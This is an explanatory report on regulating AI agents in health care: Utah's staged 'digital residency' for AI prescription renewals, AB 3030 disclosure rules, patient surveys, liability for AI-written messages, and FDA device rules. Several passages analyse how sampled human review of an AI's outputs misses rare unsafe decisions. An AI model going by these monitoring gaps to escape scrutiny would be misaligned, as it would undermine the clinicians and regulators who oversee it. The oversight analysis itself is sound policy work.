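New doctors treat patients under supervision and gain independence over several years. Utah's officials are considering a similar model for AI, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school, then a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and then continued enforcement. TechTarget reports that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has also called for a licensing framework.

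A staged trial has clear advantages over granting an AI autonomy based on laboratory tests. It exposes the AI to real patients, who give incomplete answers and take unexpected combinations of drugs, while a physician can still intervene. It also lets the state stop if the results are poor.

But software, unlike a doctor who has finished training, can be changed overnight. If Doctronic tunes its AI to approve more renewals, the results from the more cautious version no longer apply to the one in use. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes that get less scrutiny than the original product. Pavelle already hopes to add diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs, which include popular weight-loss injections.

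Software has the advantage that a company can retest it on old cases. Doctronic logs every decision, so it could run each new version on past requests and send physicians the ones where the decision changed. That wouldn't show how a new version interviews patients, since past patients answered only the old version's questions. After a major change, the AI should therefore return to phase one for at least some patients.

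The larger difficulty is that physicians will review a smaller share of renewals just as the remaining errors become harder to find. Reviewing a few hundred renewals can reveal a mistake that happens once in 20 cases, but it can't rule out one that kills a patient once in 5,000. By phase three, physicians will read at most a tenth of the renewals. Suppose 10 unsafe renewals go out in one month. A random 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of them, and a 5% sample has about a 60% chance. Even if the sample includes one, the physician has to recognize it, and the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks by then.

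Under random sampling, reviewers also spend most of their time on safe renewals. Physicians could instead review every renewal for blood thinners and only a few for allergy tablets. The state could link renewals to later emergency visits and hospital stays, which would reveal harms that neither the AI nor the reviewer noticed at the time.

A good record on one drug is also weak evidence for another. An AI that handles thousands of statin renewals well may still miss that a patient on apixaban has started taking ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. The change from 250 patients overall to 250 prescriptions per group partly addresses this, but the groups are based on the type of disease or drug, not the danger of a mistake. The agreement lists low-dose aspirin and apixaban in the same class, so uneventful aspirin renewals could help the AI qualify to renew apixaban autonomously.

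## What patients must be told and what they want

A patient who asks Doctronic for a prescription renewal goes to the company's website and presumably knows that software will assess the request, but a patient who writes to their own doctor may not know that AI drafted the reply. Since 2025, California has required some health care providers to tell patients when AI generated a message, but the law makes a large exception for messages that a clinician has reviewed.

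### What California's AB 3030 requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024), or AB 3030, applies to health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information". The law defines this as information about a patient's health status and excludes administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. Legislators added the clinical limit during debate on the bill, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024). The law took effect on January 1, 2025, as ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications* notes.

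Each covered communication needs a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. Where the disclaimer goes depends on the medium:

- **Letters, emails and other occasional messages:** prominently at the beginning.
- **Chat and other continuous online interactions:** on display throughout.
- **Phone calls and other audio:** spoken at the start and again at the end.
- **Video:** on display throughout.

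A portal reply that nobody reviewed would presumably count as an occasional message. A call from an agent like Polaris would need both spoken disclaimers.

The communication must also give clear instructions for contacting a person. That person can be a clinician, an employee of the practice or another "appropriate person", so a receptionist's phone number is probably enough. The law sets no limit on the wait, so a patient who gets a worrying answer at 2 a.m. may be told to call an office that opens at 9.

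None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the communication. Physicians, nurses and pharmacists qualify. Medical assistants handle many portal messages, but California doesn't license them, so their approval probably doesn't count. A clinic where they send AI-drafted replies about symptoms would then have to label those replies unless a nurse or doctor also read them.

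AB 3030 also doesn't directly regulate what the messages contain, as LexBlog points out. A message with the right label and a working phone number complies with this law even if its medical advice is wrong.

### An approved draft, a chat answer and a scheduling text

The reply to the UC San Diego patient with the sore elbow concerned the patient's health, but AB 3030 would not require a disclaimer because a physician had read the AI draft. The physician rewrote most of the draft, but the reply would also need no disclaimer if the physician had read it and sent it unchanged.

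Sutter Health is in California, so the law covers Ask Emmie's answers about a patient's chart. If a patient asks about a high potassium result, Emmie answers before any clinician sees the exchange, so the disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person must stay on the screen throughout the chat. A general question about what potassium does is arguably outside the law, because the answer contains nothing about the patient, but Sutter would gain little by switching the disclaimer off for it.

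A text that reads "Your appointment is on Thursday at 2 p.m." is administrative and needs no disclaimer. If it also tells the patient to skip a blood thinner that morning, it probably needs one. Refills are harder to classify because the law's examples of administrative matters don't include them. A message about renewing lisinopril relates to the patient's blood pressure, so a cautious clinic would include the disclaimer.

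Under the administrative exclusion, the patient who asked to move an appointment because their chest had been tight may not be told how to reach a human, even though they need one urgently. If the scheduling agent misses the symptom, it sends an ordinary booking confirmation, which needs neither a disclaimer nor instructions for reaching a human. A health system could fix this at almost no cost by putting a phone number and emergency advice in every automated message.

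### What the exemption encourages

In practice, the exemption gives health systems only a small incentive to keep a clinician involved. A disclaimer adds one line of text, while review takes a clinician perhaps half a minute or more per message. A hospital that wanted to drop review would probably not keep it just to avoid the disclaimer, unless it expected the disclaimer to put patients off.

The exemption has more effect on hospitals that already require review. AB 3030 gives them no reason to tell patients about the AI, and most organizations that use drafting tools require review. Patients in California may therefore receive many AI-drafted replies about their health without seeing a disclaimer.

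There is a decent case for not requiring an AI label on replies that a clinician has approved. A clinician who approves a reply adopts it as their own, and clinicians have long sent template text without saying so. If every reply carried a label, patients might stop noticing labels, including those on chat answers that no clinician has checked.

That case depends on someone actually reviewing the draft, but the law doesn't define "read and reviewed". It doesn't require the reviewer to check the chart or record what they did. A nurse who skims a draft for four seconds can claim the same exemption as one who verifies every sentence. In the planted-error experiment, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. A California patient who received one of those replies would have had no warning that AI had written it.

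The exemption also doesn't explicitly require the review to happen before the message is sent, though that is the natural reading, since a disclaimer has to be in the message when it goes out. A health system that reviews an agent's messages the next morning might still argue that it qualifies. The legislature could close that gap by adding a few words.

### Disclosure rules in Texas and the European Union

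The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, has no exemption for reviewed messages. A provider that uses an AI system in relation to a patient's care must disclose that use by the date the provider first delivers the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. This covers more uses of AI than California's law, but patients may learn less from it. One notice among the forms at a first visit might satisfy the rule, and the patient would not know which later messages AI had helped to write.

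From August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty isn't limited to clinical subjects, so it covers a scheduling chatbot that California would exempt. It would also cover Dora's calls to patients in Maastricht, but probably not the drafts in Groningen, because those patients are dealing with the clinician who sends the reply.

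### How a label changes what patients think of a reply

According to Platt (2026), 95.2% of people in a national survey wanted to be notified when AI is used in health care, and 62.7% called notification very important. Hospitals might still hesitate to notify patients if the notice made patients trust or like the replies much less.

*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys conducted at Duke in late 2023. The researchers sent them to a volunteer committee that advises the health system, and 1,455 of its 2,511 members responded. Each survey showed a reply to an imaginary patient's message, which was a refill request, a question about a side effect or a question about a scan that might show cancer. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written the reply, and it came with a note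 attributing it to a human, a note attributing it to AI, or no note. The researchers assigned these combinations at random, so some of the notes were false.

People preferred the AI's replies, which tended to be longer and more detailed. On a 5-point scale, the AI's replies scored 0.30 points higher than human replies for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for how cared for people felt. But regardless of who wrote the reply, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when it was labeled as AI than when it was labeled as human, and 0.09 points lower than when it had no label. 78% were satisfied with replies labeled as AI, 82% with replies labeled as human and 81% with unlabeled ones.

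The label therefore lowered scores by less than the AI's longer replies raised them. Cavalier and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two effects. If the effects add up, an AI reply with an honest label would still score about 0.17 points above a physician's reply with an honest label. Hiding the use of AI does very little to keep a hospital's patients happy.

People rated unlabeled replies about the same as replies labeled as human, and the researchers suggest that patients may assume a human wrote a reply unless told otherwise. If so, California's exemption leaves many patients with a false belief about who wrote to them. Cavalier and colleagues argue that patients have a right to know the source of information about their care, and recommend disclosure despite the small drop in satisfaction.

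The study is limited because respondents judged replies about a hypothetical patient's problem rather than their own. They were also older and better educated than most patients, with a median age of 57. Two of the study's physicians checked the AI replies for accuracy and made minimal changes, so the ratings apply to replies that a clinician has reviewed. Patients may also react differently to the word "AI" now, three years later.

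Cavalier and colleagues then asked people to rank five disclosure statements. The most popular, ranked first by 33%, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It was also the shortest, and Duke was adopting it. It is an odd disclosure because it doesn't mention AI and credits the doctor with the writing. That credit is fair if the doctor rewrote most of the draft but misleading if the doctor approved it unchanged. The statement also wouldn't meet AB 3030's requirement for an unreviewed message. "AI drafted this reply and Dr. T. reviewed it" is shorter and more accurate.

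Most of the 40 patients in the interview study also wanted to know when AI had drafted a message, but TechTarget reports that they had no clear preference about the wording or the timing. Platt says patients also want to know about privacy protections, bias and fairness, and safety and efficacy. A one-line disclaimer covers none of these topics, and a long explanation above every reply would make the medical advice hard to find. A link to a short page about the tool would probably be enough.

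### When patients would wait for a clinician

Columbia University's School of Nursing surveyed 1,185 US adults and found that 57.4% preferred a faster AI answer for logistics. JAMA Network Open published the survey on October 14, 2026. According to TechTarget, 50.6% preferred the faster answer for general nonmedical questions. For a medical question, such as one about a new symptom, 63.1% would wait for a health care professional.

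Press accounts differ on what these people would be waiting for. TechTarget says they would hear from a clinician directly. *Maioria dos pacientes não segue orientações de saúde feitas por IA*, an article in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, reports that they would wait up to 48 hours for a doctor or nurse to review and edit an AI reply. If this more specific account is right, the 63.1% supported the approved drafts that hospitals already use, not a return to replies written without AI. Natalie Benda, who led the study, said that people with a medical question want to hear from their clinician and not an AI, but a preference for reviewed AI replies would not show that.

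The survey assumed a 48-hour wait for review, but clinicians at WashU answer about 95% of messages within half a day. Even more people might choose review if the wait were that short, and fewer might if replies took several days.

More than four in ten people did not choose the faster AI answer even for logistics, and more than a third did not choose to wait on medical questions. A health system that gives everyone what the majority prefers will therefore disappoint many patients.

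In the Duke experiment, by contrast, the label lowered satisfaction about as much for a refill as for a possible cancer. Cavalier and colleagues had expected the topic to matter. In their 2025 paper, they suggested that patients hadn't yet formed detailed views about when AI is acceptable, and the Columbia results could mean that they have since done so. But the two studies also asked different things, since Duke's respondents rated a finished reply while Columbia's had to choose between speed and review.

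The 40 patients interviewed, all from one academic medical center, mostly saw portal messages as a way to get something done. They didn't mind a refill reply that sounded clerical, and many thought AI could help busy clinicians answer sooner. But when a message involved anxiety or a worrying test result, they expected more care and reassurance. Some wanted the clinician to write the reply personally or talk to them face to face.

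Patients also value things other than review. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* describes another survey, in which having a clinician present raised the likelihood that people chose an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%. People also preferred AI that performed at least as well as specialists, and FDA approval increased their confidence. Some patients may want a clinician's review mainly because they have no other evidence that the answer is right.

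### Whether preferences should set the degree of autonomy

The strongest reason to follow patients' preferences is that patients bear the consequences. They know how much a two-day wait would worry them and whether they can afford another day off work. They already make a similar choice with test results. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, cites a national survey in which most US portal users preferred to see results immediately, even before their clinician had reviewed them.

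But a lab result is the same whether or not a doctor has seen it, whereas an AI answer may be wrong, and the patient usually can't tell. To choose sensibly between a fast answer and a reviewed one, patients would need to know how often each is wrong, and health systems haven't published those figures for their chat assistants. Patients may also overestimate how much review protects them.

Patients also choose between an instant answer and a clinician's review based on what they think they are asking. The man with sore thighs and dark urine thinks he has a question about exercise, so he might choose the instant answer. The patient who wants more lisinopril thinks the dizziness is incidental to the request. Both might prefer review if they knew how a clinician would interpret their symptoms. Patients who prefer fast refills have therefore not consented to an agent that overlooks a symptom in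 the request.

Experience with AI also changes patients' preferences. After patients talked to AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, their general attitudes to AI improved, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. But a physician was watching those conversations, so the improvement came from using a supervised system and would be a poor argument for removing the physician.

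All this suggests that patients should be free to ask for more human review than the hospital's rules require, but not for less than safety requires. Having a person handle even their bookings only takes patients more time, but an instant, unreviewed answer about chest pain could endanger them.

Within those limits, the portal could offer patients a setting for AI replies. Dutch portal users could choose how long to delay their lab results, and most chose one day. Some later shortened the delay because they wanted time to prepare for appointments, while others lengthened it because the results were hard to understand. The setting for AI replies should be as easy to change, and patients should be able to override it for a single message. Cavalier and colleagues say that letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI at all is ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. AB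 3030 doesn't give patients that choice. It entitles them to a notice and a way to contact someone, but not to a clinician's review.

### Patients who would trade review for speed

For some patients, waiting is dangerous in itself. Let *u* be the chance that an unreviewed answer causes harm, *m* the share of harmful answers that a reviewer misses, and *d* the chance that waiting for the review causes harm. Reviewed answers then cause harm at a rate of about *u* × *m*, plus *d* for the wait. The immediate answer is safer only if:

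u < u × m + d, which is the same as d > u × (1 − m)

Suppose that 1% of unreviewed answers cause harm. If reviewers caught every error, sending answers without review would be safer only if waiting for review harmed more than 1 patient in 100. With the miss rate of 0.666 from the planted-error experiment, that threshold falls to about 1 in 300, so a long wait is harder to justify when review is poor. The formula weights all harm equally and leaves out patients who would seek care elsewhere while they wait. It also doesn't apply to emergencies, where the patient should neither wait nor rely on a chatbot's answer.

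For a question about a mild rash and a wait of half a day, *d* is close to zero, so review is clearly better. The choice is less clear for people who can't reach a clinician quickly. In *Dialoguing with algorithms*, a study of older adults with several chronic conditions, one participant had palpitations after eleven at night and wondered whether a new blood pressure drug was the cause. Their son was asleep and the hospital was far away. An AI listed possible causes and suggested monitoring their blood pressure, and the participant stopped worrying.

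That patient got an answer hours before any clinic opened. But palpitations can be a sign of a dangerous heart rhythm, and reassurance could have kept them at home when they needed an ambulance. The best option for this patient is probably a nurse on the phone at night, rather than an unsupervised chatbot or a reply the next day. Where no nurse is available, an AI that asks about fainting and chest pain and sends the patient to emergency care when in doubt may well be better than nothing.

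Many people prefer a human therapist even though long waits are common in mental health care. In the Columbia survey, 64% said they would probably use a licensed therapist after a three-month wait, compared with 50% for a therapist-monitored chatbot available within a month and 44% for a chatbot alone, available immediately. Harvard Gazette's *Mental health chatbots for kids?* (2026) describes a survey of 572 parents in which 76% were uncomfortable with AI therapy for their children, and waiting times ranked low among their concerns.

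Young people may not share their parents' caution. The same article cites a study in which 19% of people aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice, often without telling their parents. These are different people from the parents surveyed, so the figures don't prove that anyone acts against their own stated preference. Still, refusing to offer a supervised tool probably won't keep teenagers away from unsupervised ones.

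Patients can also prefer speed because their alternatives are bad. In *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations for the Design and Implementation*, one participant welcomed AI support because it might spare them a wait of three to six months to see their doctor. In the Columbia survey, people who reported discrimination in a medical setting were more open to AI answers to medical questions. The press accounts don't give a reason, but some of these people may expect less from clinicians. If health systems treat this openness as consent, patients with the worst access to doctors could get the least human review.

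A hospital can also influence the choice through how quickly its clinicians reply. If they take a week, more patients will pick the AI's instant answer, and the hospital can report that patients prefer AI. Before it treats those choices as a preference, the hospital should tell patients how long a reviewed reply will take and check how many still choose the AI when that wait is short.

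## Who is responsible for a message an agent sends

A patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks through the patient portal whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The reply is that it is safe. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining, and apixaban makes any bleeding there harder to stop. After taking ibuprofen for a week, she is hospitalized with a bleeding ulcer.

A patient can't sue an AI agent, and the agent has no medical license to lose, so responsibility for a message it sends has to fall on the clinician, the health system or the vendor. How they share it depends largely on whether anyone read the message before the patient did. State law governs most injury claims in the US, so the details vary by state.

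### The rules a court would start from

A court could hear her case without any new law on AI. The table's first three columns outline settled law, and the last lists open questions.

| Ground for the claim | What the patient must show | Who pays | What is unsettled for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and so injured her | The careless person, usually through insurance | How carefully a clinician must check a draft |
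| Employer liability | An employee was negligent while doing their job | The employer | Whether an agent's mistake can count like an employee's |
| The hospital's own duty | The hospital was careless in its policies, equipment, staffing or supervision | The hospital | How much supervision an agent needs |
| Product liability | A product's design or warnings were defective and injured her | The maker, sometimes the seller | Whether the software is a product at all |

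The standard of care is the level of skill and caution the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same situation. The hospital's own duty is usually traced to *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), in which the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a hospital after a young football player lost a leg because of a badly managed cast. Many states, but not all, now recognize some version of this duty.

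On any of these grounds, the patient must also prove that the message caused her injury. This is hard because apixaban can cause bleeding on its own. If ibuprofen multiplies her risk by R, the chance that it caused a given bleed is roughly 1 − 1/R. At R = 2 that is 50%, just short of the "more likely than not" that a civil court requires. At R = 3 it is 67%. Her lawyers would therefore want evidence specific to her, such as years on apixaban without a bleed. They would also have to show that she relied on the reply and wouldn't have taken the ibuprofen anyway.

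### If a clinician approved the draft

Suppose her physician skimmed the draft and sent it. As her doctor, he owed her a duty. He also had the best chance to prevent the harm, because her chart listed apixaban and he could have deleted the sentence.

He can't defend himself by saying that AI wrote the reply, because he gave the advice when he sent it. Few experts would testify that a reasonable physician would tell a patient on apixaban that ibuprofen is safe. He might argue that his lapse was normal by citing the planted-error experiment, in which most physicians missed each error. But the legal standard is what a reasonable physician should do, and common carelessness isn't automatically reasonable. The legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen predicted in 2019 that physicians who follow the standard of care will generally avoid liability whatever the AI recommends. That doesn't help him,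 because he followed a draft that departed from the standard.

If the hospital employs him, it pays for his negligence. If he belongs to an independent practice, she may still argue that the hospital's portal made him look like hospital staff, and some courts hold hospitals liable on that basis.

The hospital itself may also be at fault. EHRs commonly warn about drug interactions when a clinician orders a medicine, but here the patient buys ibuprofen at a pharmacy, so there is no order to trigger a warning. Unless the hospital checks the text of each draft against the patient's medication list, the physician is the only safeguard.

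The vendor would argue that it wrote the draft for a trained reader. Drug makers have a similar defense in most states, where they can generally meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber. It is unclear whether courts will extend this defense to AI drafts. The patient would answer that the vendor could foresee that busy reviewers miss errors, and someone else's foreseeable mistake doesn't necessarily excuse the maker.

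### If the agent sent it and staff review a sample

Now suppose the agent replied by itself and staff check 10% of its messages at the end of each week. The patient's physician may not know the exchange took place. He would be hard to blame unless he had agreed to supervise the agent or had let it write in his name.

Patients usually get compensation from a hospital by showing that one of its employees was careless, which they can't do if no employee was. Some scholars propose treating AI like an employee, so that the hospital would pay whenever an agent's answer falls below what the law expects of a clinician. Until courts adopt that idea, the patient must show either that a person made a mistake, perhaps whoever approved the agent to answer medication questions, or that the hospital failed as an organization.

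Her best claim is probably that the hospital breached its own duty to her. The hospital treats her, runs the portal and chose what the agent could answer. Her lawyers would ask why it let the agent answer questions about medicines without an interaction check, and why staff didn't look at the message until days after she took the first tablet.

The sample helps later patients more. If the agent gives the same wrong answer to 20 people in a month, a 10% sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one of those messages. If reviewers miss errors at the rate found in the planted-error experiment, the chance that anyone notices the mistake falls to about 49%.

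Finding the error also changes the hospital's legal position. If the hospital finds it on Friday and leaves the agent running, it will have a very hard time defending itself in a lawsuit by a patient who bleeds the following week. The hospital would also be wise to search for the other 19 patients and phone them.

### If the agent sent it and nobody looks

A hospital still has a duty to its patients if it decides not to check the agent's messages. Courts ask what a careful hospital should have known as well as what the hospital actually knew, so being unaware of the bad answers may not protect it. Its best defense would be thorough testing before launch, though the results quickly become outdated if the vendor changes the model or the hospital changes its instructions to the agent.

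Product liability matters most in this arrangement. A vendor that designed the agent to answer patients on its own can't claim that it relied on a clinician to catch mistakes. In many states, the patient would have to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Good examples would be an agent that checked its answer against her medication list, or one that passed every question about blood thinners to a pharmacist. A notice that AI can make mistakes is a weak warning because it doesn't identify which mistake could put her in the hospital.

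First she would have to persuade the court that the software is a product, since courts have often treated software and information as services or ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide to proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A false sentence about ibuprofen could be treated as a design flaw or as an expressed idea. The ruling came early in the case and doesn't bind other courts.

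A patient may also struggle to prove what the agent told her. Sutter, for example, keeps Emmie's chats outside the legal medical record. A court could still order a hospital to hand over such chats, but only if the hospital has kept them.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and its limits

No US court appears to have ruled on an AI-written message from a health system to a patient, and no such pending case is widely known. Lawyers looking for a ruling on a chatbot's false statement to a customer often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

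In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days but didn't get the discount.

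The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

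By the same reasoning, a hospital couldn't avoid responsibility for the ibuprofen answer by blaming its assistant or pointing to a correct drug leaflet elsewhere in the portal. But the rule in *Moffatt* is a negligence rule, so a company that took reasonable care could win even if its chatbot was wrong. Air Canada offered no information about how its chatbot worked, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how much testing or monitoring is enough, which would be the main dispute in a hospital case.

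The Moffatt decision carries little legal weight in the US. A single tribunal member decided the small claim on written evidence, ruling for a customer without a lawyer against an airline represented by an employee. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told a mailing list of legal scholars that it was low-level and "only rather superficially analyzed". The case also involved a financial loss rather than a medical injury such as a bleeding ulcer. However, Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the result an incremental development of the law on automated tools, and a US court could reach the same result through ordinary negligence.

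The case also leaves open whether contract terms could protect a company. Air Canada claimed that its conditions of carriage protected it but never produced the relevant part, so the tribunal rejected that defense for lack of proof.

### What professional bodies ask of doctors and hospitals

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds the physician ultimately responsible for using AI and for any resulting harm. A physician who follows an AI's advice should be able to give a reason for doing so. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

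That policy clearly covers the physician who approved the ibuprofen draft. It is much less useful if no physician saw the message, because boards regulate licensees, not tools. The FSMB seems to have anticipated this problem, since it advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine so that they keep oversight of whoever provides care, "human or otherwise".

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) set up a workgroup in May 2026 to draft recommendations or model guidelines, according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026). The group will also study AI services sold directly to consumers. Two months later, Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), signed by eleven organizations, asked the FSMB to have boards oppose AI prescription renewals until someone has reviewed their legality,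 safety and accountability.

The AMA's 2019 policy on AI places more of the burden on developers and institutions. It holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know and reduce a system's risks. An organization that requires the use of an AI system should be liable if that requirement prevents anyone from reducing the risk. The policy also holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for its failures.

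Some AMA members want stricter rules. A resolution for the 2026 annual meeting calls for model legislation declaring that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It would also bar the FSMB from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The resolution becomes AMA policy only if delegates adopt it.

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The guidance is for organizations and covers patient communication and scheduling as well as diagnosis. They advise hospitals to put named people in charge of AI, keep the board informed, and monitor AI tools more often the closer those tools come to care decisions. They also advise recording unsafe AI recommendations in the same systems hospitals use for other safety events.

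None of this is binding. The Joint Commission has since launched a certification, which Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* describes as voluntary and limited to organizations, not individual AI products. A certificate therefore wouldn't prove that a particular agent was fit to answer questions about blood thinners. The law firm Baker Donelson suggests in *AI Governance in Health Care* that a certificate may still be relevant evidence in litigation, and that organizations without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny. This prediction is reasonable, because the patient's lawyers could use the guidance to show what careful hospitals do, and a hospital that never monitored its agent would have to explain why it did less.

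### Whether the clinician is a "moral crumple zone"

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the person protects the system's reputation.

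A physician who approves AI drafts all day could be in this position. If he reviews 300 drafts a week, 1% of them contain an important error, and he misses two-thirds of those errors, then two faulty replies go out under his name every week. He didn't choose the model, the number of drafts or the time he has to read them, but if one of those errors harms a patient, the record will show that he sent the reply.

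*Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, an online guide, criticizes the way "human-in-the-loop" has become a compliance phrase in health care. Richard Zane, the chief medical and innovation officer at UCHealth in Colorado, told Becker's (2026) that AI there can prepare an order but a clinician must accept it. He said this limit was "driven by regulation, liability, and culture", not by what the models can do.

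Defenders of clinician responsibility reply that the clinician does have control, because he can discard any draft and write his own answer. They add that he would have even less reason to read drafts if approving them carried no responsibility. Both points are right about a single message, but they don't resolve the complaint about volume, since discarding a draft doesn't give him more time for the next one.

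Another reply is that the law already spreads the financial cost of a mistake, but the physician can still face professional consequences. An employer usually pays for its physician's negligence, and the patient can also claim that the hospital gave the physician more drafts than anyone could check. However, insurers must report malpractice payments made on a physician's behalf to a federal database that hospitals consult before hiring, and a medical board can discipline the physician regardless of who pays.

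Elish's objection is strongest when it comes to discipline. The FSMB asks hospitals that select AI tools to train physicians, show them performance reports and review the tools regularly. But the boards have power over licensees, so a board can punish the physician who missed the ibuprofen error more easily than the executives who set his workload. The AMA's principle about required systems would shift some liability to the institution, but it is a policy position that courts don't have to follow.

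Hospitals could reduce the problem without waiting for courts or boards. They could let clinicians turn drafting off, limit how many drafts one person approves in an hour, and measure how many planted errors staff catch. If staff miss many of the errors and the hospital changes nothing, those records would be strong evidence that the hospital is at fault.

### When patient-facing software is a medical device

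US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions that Congress created in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from January, explains the exception for software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
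2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An agent that answers the patient directly fails the third condition, because under the guidance, software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Alerts that warn clinicians about drug interactions are among the guidance's examples of software that can stay outside the definition. Whether device law covers software that warns about taking apixaban with ibuprofen may therefore depend on whether it warns the patient or the physician.

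A draft that a professional approves before it goes to the patient is harder to classify. The professional reads it first, but a bare sentence saying that ibuprofen is safe gives them no basis to review. A vendor would have a better case if the software showed the patient's apixaban prescription and the source of the advice beside the draft. Scheduling and billing agents are easier to classify because Congress separately excluded software for a health facility's administrative support.

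The FDA may not act even when a product meets the definition. It says that it doesn't currently enforce device requirements for some functions, based on their risk, and its guidance isn't legally binding. But a company can't avoid the definition just by describing its product differently. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* makes this point about ChatGPT Health, which is marketed as not being a diagnostic tool. A hospital assistant that is described the same way could still meet the definition if it tells patients which painkillers are safe.

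The FDA doesn't appear to have authorized any generative AI device so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In March 2026 the agency did give a patient-facing app from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which can speed up review but isn't approval. The US Supreme Court has held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many injury claims under state law, so a vendor whose agent never went through that process can't use this defense.

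The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covers agents. The paper would rate risk by how independently a device acts and how bad an error's consequences could be, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It would treat a function under continuous clinician supervision differently from one that acts alone.

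Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients less directive. The ibuprofen example suggests that it doesn't, because a patient who has just read that a painkiller is safe has little reason to call anyone. The FDA's paper isn't draft guidance. The agency received hundreds of comments on it, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026), and has yet to respond to them.

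### How contracts move the cost

A contract between a hospital and a vendor determines how they split the cost of a patient's claim, but it doesn't limit what the patient can claim, because she never signed it. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026) advises health organizations to review liability caps, indemnity (a promise to cover the other side's losses), audit rights and remedies for algorithmic errors.

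A contract's cap on the vendor's liability can matter more than who was at fault. Suppose a patient wins $1 million from the hospital for harm caused mostly by the vendor's software. If the cap is one year's fees of $200,000, the hospital or its insurer pays the other $800,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims, it may end up paying even when the patient sues only the vendor.

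Contracts can also make protection conditional on how the hospital uses the product. A vendor might promise to cover losses only if a clinician approves each message. A hospital that later switches to reviewing only a sample of messages would lose that protection when it needs it more. If the hospital uses a custom agent, the vendor can also argue that the hospital's instructions caused the error.

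The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) makes contract negotiation a separate phase between vetting a vendor and installing the product. That is the right time to settle who monitors the agent. The Joint Commission and CHAI tell hospitals to discuss this before they buy, and recommend a channel through which the vendor reports model changes so that the hospital can retest the agent.

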